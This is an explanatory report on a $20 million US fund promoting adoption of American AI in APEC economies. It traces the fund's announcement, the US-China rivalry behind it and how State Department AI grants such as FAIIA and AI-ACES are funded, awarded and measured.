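# The $20 million US fund for the adoption of American AI in APEC economies

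## What APEC is and why the United States promotes its AI there

The United States has a $20 million fund to help economies around the Pacific adopt American artificial intelligence. Casey Mace, the US representative to the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), spoke about the fund in February 2026, while APEC officials were meeting in southern China, according to Reuters' *US pushes AI funding, fisheries tech at APEC amid China rivalry* (2026).

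### How APEC works

APEC began in 1989 as an informal dialogue among twelve members, including the United States. It now has 21, ranging from China, Japan and Russia to Brunei and Papua New Guinea. APEC's *What is Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation?* explains that the forum calls its members economies rather than countries because they deal with one another as economic entities. The term also allowed Hong Kong and Taiwan (under the name Chinese Taipei) to join together with China in November 1991 without anyone having to settle whether each was a country.

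APEC's members decide by consensus, each with an equal say, and their commitments are voluntary and non-binding. APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts this with the World Trade Organization, whose members take on treaty obligations. An APEC text therefore cannot oblige Thailand to buy American chips or stop it from buying Chinese ones.

APEC's *How we work* describes how work moves up through the organization over a year. At the lowest level, working groups of officials and specialists share practices, do research and run training. Four committees coordinate them. Above the committees, senior officials represent their economies between the bigger meetings. They meet several times a year, oversee the groups and draft recommendations for ministers. Foreign and trade ministers meet annually, and ministers for fields such as finance or energy hold their own meetings. The leaders' summit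 sets the direction for all the levels below it.

AI has now come up at most of these levels. APEC's science and technology group discussed it in Guangzhou on 2 February 2026, where members called for closer coordination (APEC, *Economies Press for Open Innovation as Science, Technology and AI Reshape Growth*, 2026). Three months earlier, the leaders had endorsed an APEC AI Initiative at their summit in Gyeongju, South Korea (APEC, 2025).

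APEC has a new host every year, which names the chair of the senior officials' meetings. South Korea hosted in 2025 and China in 2026, and Viet Nam will host in 2027. At the Shenzhen summit, the leaders adopted a closing document on 19 November 2026 (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). Mace was therefore promoting American AI at meetings chaired by China, the main rival supplier.

Mace is the US senior official, a State Department post. Mace was appointed in August 2025 and also oversees the economic policy office in the department's East Asia bureau, according to the biography in *Casey Mace*, from the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) in Washington.

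APEC has little money to give. Its members' annual dues total $5 million, which has to cover both the secretariat in Singapore and projects. The $20 million US fund is four times as large. Members also make voluntary contributions, which are usually modest. Chinese Taipei gave $650,000 in December 2025 and has given a little over $13 million to date, according to Scoop's *Chinese Taipei Contributes USD 650,000 To Strengthen Economic And Technical Cooperation*. This money pays for workshops, short courses and studies. In its guidance for people who run projects, APEC describes most projects as transfers of knowledge and skills between members.

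A member can also pay for all or part of a project itself, and some members run whole programs of their own alongside the forum. The United States did this with US-SEGA ("United States – Support for Economic Growth in Asia"), a six-year project that the consulting firm Nathan Associates carried out. The US Agency for International Development paid for it and managed it jointly with the State Department. According to Integra (2024), another consultancy, one of its three components dealt with APEC programming, and the project's aims included good governance, regional cooperation and larger markets for US goods and services. Because one member funds and manages such a project, it does not need consensus among all 21. The $20 million fund looks much more like US-SEGA than like a project funded from APEC's central budget.

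### What it takes to adopt AI

Adoption means the use of AI by governments, firms and people, as distinct from its development. A health ministry that wants software to flag suspicious chest X-rays in its district hospitals, for example, needs computing power: servers with specialized chips, either in its own building or rented over the internet as a cloud service. It also needs a model, the trained program that recognizes suspicious X-rays. The X-rays must be in a digital format the software can read, and someone must have labeled enough of them to check whether the model works on local patients. Radiologists must learn when to overrule the model. The ministry also needs rules on who may see the images and who is responsible for a missed tumor.

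Obtaining an AI model is often easier than putting it to use. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House identified the domestic bottleneck as "limited and slow adoption", especially in large, established organizations. In healthcare, for example, it cited distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulations, and a lack of clear standards for managing the risks. Poorer economies have more basic gaps. In advice to the US Commerce Department, the think tank IFP (the Institute for Progress) pointed to unstable electricity, weak internet connections, and governments that have high ambitions for AI but no clear idea of what they want it to do. It also cited a one-gigawatt data center project in Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which has reportedly stalled, and concluded that sellers should match the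 size of a project to real demand.

Organizations can adopt AI quickly when they already have what they need to use it. The US State Department introduced an AI chat tool that reached 62,000 employees at posts around the world within two years, according to the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that helps agencies renew their computer systems. The department wrote oversight standards and trained staff during the rollout. Estimates of the time saved vary widely. Users reported saving an average of two hours a week, which would total about 124,000 hours across 62,000 people, while the fund counts 20,000 hours a week across the most common uses. The higher estimate relies on users' impressions of their own work, though the lower one may leave out a good deal of the time saved.

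A company can sell a ministry any one of these pieces. A full-stack package is the sale of all the technical ones together. President Trump listed the required contents in an executive order of 23 July 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025):

- chips, servers, data storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for moving and labeling data
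- AI models
- security measures for the models and systems
- applications for a particular use, such as healthcare, education or agriculture

For the health ministry, this would mean one group of companies supplying everything from the servers to the screen on which the radiologist sees a flagged X-ray. That suits a buyer with few engineers, but it also makes the buyer dependent on those companies. The ministry would still have to provide the staff and the rules.

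Buyers can probably act most independently at the model layer, because some models are open-weight. With a closed model, the customer sends its data to the developer's system, or to a cloud company that hosts the model, and gets answers back. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds), so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. A hospital whose patient records may not leave the building can use such a model. In the Action Plan, the White House noted that many businesses and governments hold sensitive data that they cannot send to closed vendors, and it promised to support American open-weight developers. But open weights can also work against a country that wants to sell the full stack, because a ministry that has downloaded a model can keep using it without buying anything else from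 that country, and nobody can switch it off from abroad.

### Why the United States wants others to use its AI

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released on the same day as the executive order, calls on the government to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". The order shares this goal, extends it to governance models (ways of regulating and supervising AI), and adds the goal of making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. To pursue both goals, Trump told the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which selects full-stack packages and promotes them to foreign buyers.

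Less than two weeks later, on 5 August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, presented the offer to APEC's digital and AI ministers in Incheon, South Korea. He said each economy could follow Europe into "fear and overregulation" or "take our offered handshake and make a deal" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*). He proposed almost nothing for APEC to decide as a body. Instead, he hoped that AI would be a tool for bilateral diplomacy, and promised packages fitted to each customer nation. This partly explains why the United States promotes its AI at a forum that cannot bind its members. APEC brings ministers from many possible customers into one room, and the United States can make a deal with any of them without the others' consent.

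A supplier country's most obvious reason to promote its AI abroad is sales. American companies are already well ahead. According to IFP, in 2025 they accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centers outside the United States and operated more than a quarter of those data centers. IFP wants the government to favor cloud services over one-off hardware sales, because subscriptions bring in revenue every year and because a customer that buys only American chips could still run Chinese software on them.

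One objection is that companies with such a lead may not need the help. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned the administration against using the program to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. IFP argues that companies have too little incentive to move quickly in developing markets, and that public money should go to places where American firms are weak or face Chinese competition, such as Indonesia. If that is right, the case for spending on adoption within APEC is strong for economies that American cloud companies would otherwise reach late, and weak for rich ones that they already serve.

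The United States also gains, more slowly, when other countries adopt its standards. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that a health ministry that runs American diagnostic tools also takes on the privacy, security and auditing practices built into them, and that its vendors answer to US law. The piece calls the choice "nearly impossible to reverse" once the infrastructure is in place, which seems too strong as a general claim. A ministry can replace a chat tool in months, but moving a national hospital system to another supplier's cloud would also mean moving the records and connected software and changing the staff's habits. The first choice of supplier matters more when a system is deeply embedded in daily work, which is why both IFP and the administration treat the current opportunity as temporary.

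The third reason is dependence, and here the interests of seller and buyer clearly diverge. Washington does not want its partners to rely on Chinese technology, which Beijing might use as leverage. But the partners can apply the same reasoning to American technology. IFP counts it as a security advantage that US operators of cloud services can check who their customers are and cut off access if necessary, and a cautious government will see those same powers as a risk. IFP sums up the position of most countries as wanting American technology without American dependency. In Incheon, Kratsios tried to address this concern by promising the ministers "AI sovereignty" and data privacy, and by presenting American property rights, and even Americans' readiness to sue, as protection for foreign customers. That may not reassure an economy that wants guarantees under its own law.

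The United States also limits what it sells. Export controls are rules that require a government license to send certain goods or technology abroad, and for AI they apply chiefly to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Biden administration relied heavily on such controls and in January 2025 proposed worldwide rules on access to computing power, which angered allies; as CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, recounts, Trump withdrew the proposal and turned to promotion. The controls aimed at China have stayed, however, and some have grown. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, released a rule to stop buyers from getting around the restrictions by renting chips remotely in third countries. In the same statement, BIS (2026) declared itself committed to the "global adoption of American technology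 for legitimate commercial purposes". (The rule concerns "super intelligence", or SI, which is the term that the department now uses for AI.)

Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the new rule means closer scrutiny of chip sales to third-party data centers abroad. An APEC economy that wants a data center with American chips may thus have to deal with the Commerce Department both as the promoter of the sale and as the office that decides whether to license it.

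## What the United States announced, and when

According to Mace, the United States announced the $20 million fund in 2025. It came to public notice in February 2026, when APEC officials met in Guangzhou and newspapers presented it as new.

### Three statements in February 2026

The Guangzhou meetings ran from 1 to 10 February and included the first senior officials' meeting of China's year as host. In a note about the meetings published on 6 February, the State Department mentioned American technology but not AI or a fund. This suggests that officials had not planned to launch the fund that week, since agencies rarely leave a new $20 million program out of their own publicity.

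The press first reported the fund on 12 February, in a Reuters story from Guangzhou. According to Reuters, Mace said that the administration "had launched" a $20 million fund to support the adoption of American AI by partner economies. The reporter paraphrased Mace, so "launched" and "fund" may not have been Mace's words, and "had launched" leaves the date open. Headlines were less careful and gave the impression that the fund began in Guangzhou. Pakistan's Express Tribune ran the Reuters text under the line "Washington unveils $20m AI fund at APEC amid China rivalry". *US showcases AI and fisheries tech at APEC*, in the trade publication Baird Maritime, added that the US "launches" the fund, in the present tense.

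Mace gave a fuller version in a briefing published on 18 February. He called the money a "$20 million AI initiative", said it was announced "last year" at APEC, and mentioned a further $10 million for APEC projects. This is the best evidence on the date because it comes from the responsible official in his own words, and an official who wants coverage has no obvious reason to make a program sound older than it is.

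Voice of America (VOA), the US government's international broadcaster, published an editorial based on the briefing, *Promoting Balanced Trade Through APEC*, that credited APEC itself with announcing the initiative. This is almost certainly a mistake, because APEC would have needed China's consent to announce a program for spreading American AI. Similar names may have caused some of the confusion. In Gyeongju the leaders endorsed an "APEC Artificial Intelligence (AI) Initiative (2026-2030)" (APEC, 2025), which belongs to all the members and is separate from the $20 million US fund.

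The announcement in Guangzhou therefore publicized an existing commitment. "Launched" could still be accurate in a narrower sense if the fund, already announced, began operating in early 2026. But no call for applications or other document from that period is known that would show this.

The extra $10 million has received much less attention than the $20 million, although it is twice the combined annual dues of all APEC members. It is unclear whether the United States will pay it into APEC's accounts or spend it through its own contractors. Either way, it is separate from the AI fund, which totals $20 million, not $30 million.

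### The missing announcement of 2025

An American official could have announced the fund "last year" at any of at least three APEC gatherings: the digital and AI ministers' meeting in Incheon in August 2025, the leaders' week in Gyeongju at the end of October, or a preparatory meeting in Shenzhen in December. No original announcement from any of them has been found in English or Korean.

Kratsios named no amount and no fund for APEC in his Incheon speech, though it was an obvious occasion to announce one because he was there to promote American AI to the ministers who might buy it. He said the United States was eager to use every federal financial tool it had to support priority export packages. Most of the tools he listed were forms of finance, such as lending, guarantees, equity stakes and political risk insurance. He also offered technical assistance and feasibility studies, which are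 closest to what a $20 million adoption fund could pay for, such as advisers for a ministry or a study of whether a planned system would work. The executive order was only 13 days old, and the administration was still setting up the export program it called for. The White House published the speech as prepared for delivery, so Kratsios could have improvised a pledge, but that is unlikely.

The United States seems more likely to have announced the fund in Gyeongju, because governments like to bring money to a summit and the leaders were about to endorse their own AI initiative there. Accounts of Mace's 31 October briefing are about President Trump's departure from South Korea before the leaders' meeting began, not the fund. Asked why Trump had left, Mace answered that American participation had been very strong and robust, according to The Sun's *US participation at APEC summit very strong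 and robust, official says* (2025). He said schedules "didn't align perfectly", as VOV World, a Vietnamese broadcaster, reported, and called Trump's two days at the gathering a signal of American commitment.

Neither account mentions a fund. A new $20 million program for the region would have been a useful answer to a question about American commitment, so its absence is weak evidence that the United States had not yet announced one. Both reports are short, and Mace may have discussed AI elsewhere in the briefing.

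The last candidate for the announcement is the meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen on 11 and 12 December 2025, at which China presented its plans for 2026. NCAPEC, a US business organization that follows the forum, described both this meeting and the Gyeongju summit in some detail, including the leaders' AI initiative, a new center for paperless trade, and the visits China arranged to the drone maker DJI and the technology company Tencent. It did not mention an American AI fund, even though American companies would supply the AI.

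The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as the announcement being one line in a speech or a remark in a closed session that nobody wrote up. It matters mainly because, without the original announcement, readers cannot tell what the United States promised at the time or whether the fund has since changed in size or purpose.

### Whether the fund is meant to counter China

Reuters opened its report by saying that Washington was promoting AI exports and maritime technology as it "seeks to counter Beijing's technological and maritime influence". This is Reuters' own description of the motive. According to Reuters, Mace gave a milder purpose, describing the fund as part of a broader effort to strengthen US leadership in emerging technologies.

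A State Department spokesperson, whom Reuters did not name, used the harshest language, saying that China's AI "promotes CCP [Chinese Communist Party] propaganda and censorship" and that Beijing's vision of AI governance "seeks to enable authoritarian repression". China has rejected such accusations before and says that it supports global cooperation on AI governance. Testing Chinese models is a better way to find out whether they censor their answers in ways that matter to foreign users than relying on either government. The spokesperson's quoted remarks do not include the fund's terms or aims.

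In the February briefing, Mace spoke of convergence and cooperation with China. The rest of his message was mostly commercial. According to VOA, a delegation of more than 50 people from government and business had gone to Guangzhou to promote American technology, farm products and energy, along with economic policies friendly to US business. Mace described APEC as important for promoting exports and more balanced trade under the "America First agenda".

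The two tones can be reconciled, because Mace had good reasons to be polite whatever the fund was for. He was a guest at meetings that China chaired, and because APEC works by consensus, he needed China's agreement for anything the United States wanted the forum to adopt. Trump was also due to visit China in April, though the trip took place in May. Mace is also a career diplomat who, as KEI notes, had earlier worked at the US consulate in Guangzhou and in the State Department's China office.

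The State Department's grant documents are a better guide to policy than the tone of either official. In 2026 the department invited applications for a program to remove basic barriers to the use of AI abroad. It did so in *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)*, a notice of funding opportunity (the public document that sets a grant's terms). According to the University of Colorado Boulder's summary for university researchers, *DOS Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption*, two of the program's aims are to push back against regulation that would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership, and to counter China's "campaign to spread its authoritarian influence globally through AI technologies".

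At least one State Department program pays for AI adoption abroad partly to counter China, and Trump's executive order of July 2025 had already set a goal of reducing other countries' dependence on adversaries' AI. The $20 million fund therefore appears to serve a policy of competing with China. It is much less likely that the United States created it in response to China's year as APEC host, since Mace dates the announcement to South Korea's year as host. The United States has not published any condition that would require recipients to give up Chinese technology.

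### Fisheries surveillance at the same meetings

In Guangzhou, the United States also promoted technologies for finding boats that fish illegally. Ruth Perry, a senior State Department official for oceans and science, told Reuters that American companies were developing satellite tracking of vessels, AI-based analytics, acoustic detection systems and ocean buoys fitted with sensors. These can be used together, with satellites tracking boats over a large area and buoys and acoustic equipment detecting them at closer range. The software then searches the data for suspicious behavior, such as a boat that slows and circles inside a closed fishing ground, so that a coast guard with few ships knows where to send them.

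Perry spoke openly about the main target, China's distant-water fleet, which fishes far from its own coast. She said that the fleet was 18,000 strong, that smaller coastal states had trouble enforcing their rules against it, and that China was "a perpetrator". Reuters first put the fleet at 18 million and corrected the figure after a US official clarified it, but Baird Maritime still carries the original number. Perry also pointed to reports of an unusual level of state coordination within the fleet. China had revised its fisheries law, with the changes due to take effect in May 2026, and she wanted to see whether China would follow through.

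Reuters treated the fisheries technology and the AI fund as separate initiatives, and no official has said that the fund would pay for vessel tracking. Vessel tracking might well qualify, since software that picks out suspicious boats is American AI that a Pacific government could adopt. The need for it is also easier to explain to a finance minister than the need for AI adoption in general.

### The fund after Guangzhou

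Mace continued to travel and speak for the United States at APEC through 2026, but the available accounts of these appearances do not mention the fund. In Taiwan in early March, he sought closer economic cooperation and expressed American support for the island's participation in APEC, according to Taiwan News' *US reaffirms support for Taiwan’s participation in APEC* (2026).

On 22 May he appeared on Bloomberg TV to promote energy exports, particularly liquefied natural gas. He called APEC's members an "enormous market" for American goods and services, worth some $1.5 trillion the year before, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *US Diplomat Dangles Energy Diversification to Asia-Pacific Group* (2026). He did not mention the AI fund, but this means little because an interview about gas was unlikely to cover a small AI program.

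The State Department set out its priorities before the year's third senior officials' meeting, held in Dalian in August. *Washington pushes ‘America first’ agenda in Apec talks*, the Mexican university UDLAP's digest of a South China Morning Post report, lists agriculture and fisheries, energy, transport, health, food security, service exports and supply-chain innovation. AI is not on the list, though an AI product could fit under health or services. Half a year earlier, in Guangzhou, the United States had put AI at the front of its message. The change may reflect the Dalian agenda or a wish for calm before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States the following month. The department may also have had nothing new to report about the fund.

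The year's meetings ended as scheduled with the leaders' week in Shenzhen from 14 to 19 November (APEC, 2026). AI was prominent there, but on China's preferred terms. Chen Xu, the Chinese chair of the senior officials' meetings, said on 17 November that members were focused on the safe deployment and responsible application of AI and had reached an "important consensus" (AsiaOne, *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*, 2026). No American statement about the fund from that week has surfaced.

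By early December 2026, about a year or more after the announcement that Mace described, there was no known award from the fund and no budget record that identified it. The money may still have been spent. The State Department could have put it into an existing contract or awarded grants under another program's name, and an outsider would have trouble recognizing either.

### What is public and what is not

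The public facts about the fund fit into a short table.

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Name | No formal name. Reuters wrote of a fund, Mace of an "AI initiative" |
| Amount | $20 million |
| Purpose | To speed up the adoption of American AI in the region |
| Budget account | Unknown |
| Recipients | Unknown, including whether the money goes to governments, companies, universities or nonprofits |
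| Eligible economies | "Partner economies", in Reuters' words, with no list |
| Timetable | An announcement in 2025, with no known opening or closing date |
| Awards | None known by early December 2026 |

The name matters because a "fund" usually means money that people can apply for, while an "initiative" can be almost anything, including a group of projects that officials have already chosen. A ministry in Manila that read about a "fund" and wanted a share would not know whom to contact.

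Past practice suggests which economies could benefit. An audit report by the inspector general's office of the US Agency for International Development (USAID OIG, 2018) described how the agency, with help from State Department funding, had long supported the APEC secretariat and developing members eligible for US foreign assistance. If the same eligibility rule applies now, the likely candidates are members such as Indonesia, the Philippines, Viet Nam, Papua New Guinea and Peru, and rich members such as Japan and Australia would get only the ordinary commercial offer. The rule may not apply, because Congress and the administration can set different terms for different money, and nobody has said which terms cover this fund.

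No official has publicly excluded China either. But China seems very unlikely to receive money from the fund, because the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to it and wants other economies to rely less on Chinese technology. The phrase "partner economies" probably excludes China and Russia without naming them, which avoids openly singling out the host country at a meeting in Guangzhou.

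Some American AI work in APEC is easier to trace. The United States funds US APEC-RISE, a program that supports its engagement in the forum much as US-SEGA once did. The consulting firm Cadmus runs the program and works with the State Department on policy analysis, technical assistance and training across APEC economies, according to *Tess Perselay*, the firm's profile of the program's head. The program covers digital technology, regulatory reform, trade and investment.

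APEC's public database lists a Cadmus manager from APEC-RISE alongside a US official for two projects. The larger one, which APEC records as running from March 2026 to September 2027, includes a dialogue between policymakers and companies on AI and digital trade in each of those years. Between the two dialogues, the organizers plan to publish case studies covering AI successes, difficulties and recommendations. The US Trade Representative's office proposed the project, and Australia, Malaysia, Chinese Taipei and Thailand co-sponsor it. The other project, led by the US Department of Energy in APEC's energy working group, concerns energy infrastructure for AI and runs from May to December 2026.

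Both projects are self-funded, meaning the United States pays for them rather than APEC's central budget. The database lists the trade project's cost as $0.00, presumably because it costs APEC nothing, so the entry doesn't show how much the United States is spending. Neither entry mentions the $20 million. If the projects belong to either of Mace's sums, it is more likely the extra $10 million for APEC projects, since a dialogue on trade policy does not put American AI systems into use. The dialogue may still help American suppliers later, because its stated aim is to support conditions for "industry-led AI innovation", which is close to what the United States wants from other economies' regulation.

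A grant program like FAIIA would be a more plausible channel for the $20 million itself. The State Department runs FAIIA, which focuses on adoption and favors applicants with experience in Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The dates would also fit, since applications closed on 11 May 2026, three months after Guangzhou. But the department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy issued the notice, while Mace works in its East Asia bureau, and no known document connects the notice with the fund that Mace described.

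## How State Department money becomes an AI project abroad

The State Department usually pays an organization, often an American one, to carry out a project like this abroad, rather than sending the money directly to a foreign government ministry. Several people have to agree before that organization can hire its first trainer, and any of them can delay the money. The best available example of this process is Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA), the department's $4 million program of 2026. No public document found so far links FAIIA to the $20 million fund that Reuters reported, but if officials spend that fund through a new grant, it will have to go through much the same process.

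### From Congress to a bureau

Foreign assistance starts with an appropriation, a law in which Congress provides money for stated purposes. FAIIA's money comes from the fiscal 2024 appropriation for the Economic Support Fund, an account for assistance with economic and political aims. Fiscal 2024 began in October 2023, but Congress did not pass the law until March 2024.

The department then divides the account among countries, regions and its own bureaus, in consultation with the appropriations committees in Congress. This commonly takes months. Congress also makes some of the choices itself. For example, the Countering PRC Influence Fund is a minimum sum that Congress tells the department to set aside from several existing accounts, rather than a separate account, to counter the influence of the Chinese government and Communist Party. The minimum was $325 million in fiscal 2023. In 2024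 the department offered $3 million of this money for AI work under the title *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*. The department's *NOFO FY26 Pax Silica AI Assistance Project 2*, a notice for work with partner economies on technology supply chains, draws on another source, the International Technology Security and Innovation Fund. Mace's phrase "AI initiative" could describe money from any of these sources.

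The department must notify the committees before it commits the money, normally at least 15 days ahead. A committee leader who objects can ask the department to wait. This request, called a "hold", is informal, but departments have traditionally respected it because the same committees write next year's budget. A notification usually gives the account, the amount and the purpose, so one for the $20 million fund would answer most of the open questions about it. The department does not routinely publish these notifications.

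This process is slow. The department invited applications for FAIIA two years after Congress passed the law that funds it, and the 2024 notice came about a year and a half after its appropriation. If officials announced the $20 million before allocating it, a wait of a year or more for a call for applications would be normal.

Congress normally gives the department two years to commit Economic Support Fund money, and longer for sums that the department has already committed once. This can lead to a rush to commit money before the deadline. For a 2026 program in South Asia, the department planned to start work on 30 September, the last day of the fiscal year.

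### What the department asked for in FAIIA

Once a bureau has money, its staff make most of the policy choices when they write the notice of funding opportunity (NOFO). *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a study of more than 40,000 non-defense grant notices from 2009 to 2024, calls this "a hidden lever for AI governance". Agencies use the notices to set a program's objectives, the criteria for judging applications and the restrictions on how grantees use AI.

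FAIIA opened on 12 March 2026, when the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy posted the official listing, *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption* (2026). The program is meant to address what the State Department calls "foundational barriers" to the use of AI abroad. These include heavy regulation, Chinese influence, and a Chinese narrative, which the department calls false, that the United States restricts its partners' access to AI. Governments that have waited for American chip licenses may disagree that the narrative is false. The grant pays mostly for advice and training, but the department hopes that the countries it helps will later buy and use American AI, partly through the American AI Exports Program.

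The work covers national strategy, regulation and training. For strategy, an adviser might assess a country's electricity supply, institutions and skills, then help its government write an AI plan. For regulation, the winner could identify laws that slow AI adoption or set up a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which American companies test products under special rules. For training, officials would learn to configure and run AI systems, with cloud credits and software licenses to practice on. At the health ministry that wants software to read chest X-rays, staff could learn to run a trial and write a guide for other hospitals.

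None of these activities is compulsory. The department lists what a project "could include" and lets applicants add their own. It is firmer about the results it expects, and some go well beyond helping a ministry use AI. It expects partner countries to adopt protective measures such as export controls and investment screening, and to reduce their reliance on Chinese companies.

Only nonprofits and companies based in the United States may apply, though a ministry in Jakarta, for example, could host the project or work with the winner. The department wants applicants with expertise in AI, regulation and government modernization, and it encourages them to form consortiums, since few organizations have all three. The *Project Proposal Template for NOFO Applicants* has a space for the target countries, so applicants are the first to propose where to work.

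FAIIA's official priority region is the whole world, and its possible preference for applicants who know Southeast Asia and the Pacific Island countries only partly matches APEC's membership. Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand are members, for example, but Cambodia, Laos and every Pacific Island country except Papua New Guinea are not. FAIIA also never mentions APEC. The regional preference is therefore weak evidence that FAIIA is linked to the $20 million fund, and FAIIA could account for at most a fifth of that money.

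### From application to award

Applicants for FAIIA had 60 days to register in a federal database and submit a proposal of up to 25 pages, with a detailed budget and plans for measuring results. The State Department warns that registration can take four to eight weeks. The Bureau of South and Central Asian Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence for American Competitiveness and Economic Security (AI-ACES) in South Asia* (2026), the official listing for the South Asia program, gave applicants only 32 days, from 1 July to 2 August 2026. A firm that was not already in the database could easily have missed that deadline. Such rules favor organizations that rely on federal grants over newcomers such as small AI companies.

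Officials first throw out incomplete or ineligible applications. A panel of government experts then scores each remaining one out of 100. For FAIIA, the points are:

- 30 for the organization's experience, staff and financial management
- 30 for planning and the ability to achieve the objectives
- 20 for the design of the project
- 10 for the budget
- 5 for the plan to monitor and evaluate results
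- 5 for benefits that last after the money ends

The scores are advisory. A senior official of the bureau makes the final choice and can pass over the top-scoring proposal because of the department's foreign policy priorities or the geographic spread of the leading applications. The government can also reject every application. If two proposals tie, the one with the lower overhead rate wins.

A grants officer then writes and signs the award, and the winner may not start spending before the date in that document. The department hoped that FAIIA would begin in May 2026. That date was optimistic, because applications closed on 11 May and the department gave itself 60 days after that to notify unsuccessful applicants. The official listing, last updated two days after the deadline, does not name a winner.

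### The work and its measurement

FAIIA is a cooperative agreement, a grant in which the agency takes a substantial part in running the project. The State Department may approve one stage of the work before the next can begin, review the choice of subcontractors and check the acceptance letters for training courses. These reviews let officials correct problems early, but each one can also delay the project.

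The winner needs the department's authorization each time it draws on its $4 million, and it must explain the work or costs behind each request. The department can also end the agreement at its own convenience, including when it decides that the project no longer advances the national interest. A project that is on time and within budget can therefore lose its funding after a change of policy. This gives the host government a reason not to build an essential service on such a grant until it has another way to pay.

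The winner reports on money and progress every quarter for up to three years, so FAIIA may still be spending money in 2029 that Congress appropriated in 2024. The standard measures include the number of people trained, how many of them show improved knowledge, and the number of AI strategies and laws the project helped write. The department also wants to know how many technology deals the project supported, how many involved an American company, and what the finished ones were worth.

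These numbers would show whether the winner had been active and whether American firms had gained business, but not whether anyone still used the AI a year later or whether a hospital found more tumors. The department lists the continued operation of AI systems among its expected outcomes and could agree on extra measures with the winner. But monitoring and evaluation count for only 5 of the 100 points, so applicants have little reason to propose ambitious measures. The reports go into the department's grant files, where outsiders will not normally see them.

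### How the purpose changed between 2024 and 2026

The 2024 notice came from the same bureau as FAIIA but reads very differently. Its goal was to demonstrate "visible U.S. leadership on AI at United Nations institutions" and to build support for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The State Department required the winner to hold workshops at or alongside UN events and to train officials and civil society groups on topics including human rights risks. The department based the project on President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked after returning to office in January 2025.

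The State Department's notice *Artificial Intelligence for American Competitiveness and Economic Security (AI-ACES) in South Asia* describes a program to put American AI into partner governments' infrastructure and most important industries. The winning applicant may select and buy American technology for those governments. By the end of the program, it should have trained and certified at least 100 small and medium-sized companies to install American AI, and at least three US partners in the Indo-Pacific should have bought American equipment, "precluding reliance on Chinese-linked alternatives". None of the seven countries in the program belongs to APEC, so the $20 million is unlikely to go through it.

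| | 2024 notice | FAIIA, 2026 | AI-ACES, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $3 million | $4 million | Up to $5 million |
| Source | Fiscal 2023 Economic Support Fund, within the Countering PRC Influence Fund | Fiscal 2024 Economic Support Fund | Fiscal 2024 and 2025 Economic Support Fund |
| Main purpose | Rights-respecting AI policy and US leadership at the UN | Countries ready to buy and use American AI | American AI at work in infrastructure and key industries |
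| Countries | 12 to 24, across six regions | No fixed list | At least three of seven in South Asia |
| Who may apply | US and foreign nonprofits, companies, international and foreign public bodies | US nonprofits and companies | US and foreign nonprofits, US companies and universities, international and foreign public bodies |
| Points for monitoring and evaluation | 10 | 5 | 15 |

(The listing for AI-ACES gives the total as $2 million, but it also allows a single award of up to $5 million, so the lower figure is probably a mistake.)

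The sources of the money are a poor guide to these purposes. The department took the 2024 money from the Countering PRC Influence Fund, yet its description of that project hardly mentions China. China features heavily in FAIIA, although FAIIA's money isn't labeled as countering China. Anyone who measured American competition with China by that fund's total would count the UN workshops and miss FAIIA.

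Much stayed the same. Each notice offers a single cooperative agreement of up to three years. A panel scores applications and a senior official makes the final decision. For AI-ACES, that official must be a political appointee, who considers the president's priorities as well as the department's. In all of them, the winner trains people and helps governments write AI policy. FAIIA keeps most of the 2024 measures, with the same numbering, and adds the count of deals. One of the broader aims behind the 2024 project was already to "grow global markets" for American technology. The Trump administration made sales central and dropped most of the human rights work.

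This does not show which approach helps a partner more. After workshops at the UN, a health ministry may have good principles but no software, while an American supplier may provide working software that the ministry cannot afford after the third year.

### The aid cuts of 2025

Between the 2024 notice and FAIIA, the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run most American development aid. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development assistance, calling the aid system "not aligned with American interests". In March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the end of 83 percent of USAID's programs. He said the roughly 5,200 canceled contracts had not served the national interest and had sometimes harmed it. On 1 July the State Department took over the remaining programs. Rubio wanted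 future assistance to put trade and investment ahead of aid, and to go to countries willing to help themselves.

Congress then canceled about $8 billion of foreign aid that it had already approved, including $1.65 billion from the Economic Support Fund, the account behind all three AI notices. In late August 2025 the administration tried to cancel another $4.9 billion, so close to the end of the fiscal year that much of it could expire before Congress acted. The Supreme Court allowed the administration to keep withholding about $4 billion while the legal dispute continued. These actions made it less certain that money appropriated by Congress would reach a project.

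AI projects lost some of their support as well. USAID had paid for US-SEGA, the earlier American program for APEC. The State Department had planned its 2024 project to complement USAID's work on AI, such as an index of responsible AI in about 140 countries. USAID had staff in many developing countries who knew the ministries and could visit a project that was going wrong. The State Department has embassies, but it laid off more than 1,300 of its employees in July 2025. Many of the companies and nonprofits that carry out American projects also laid off staff after losing their contracts, and the department now wants organizations like these to apply.

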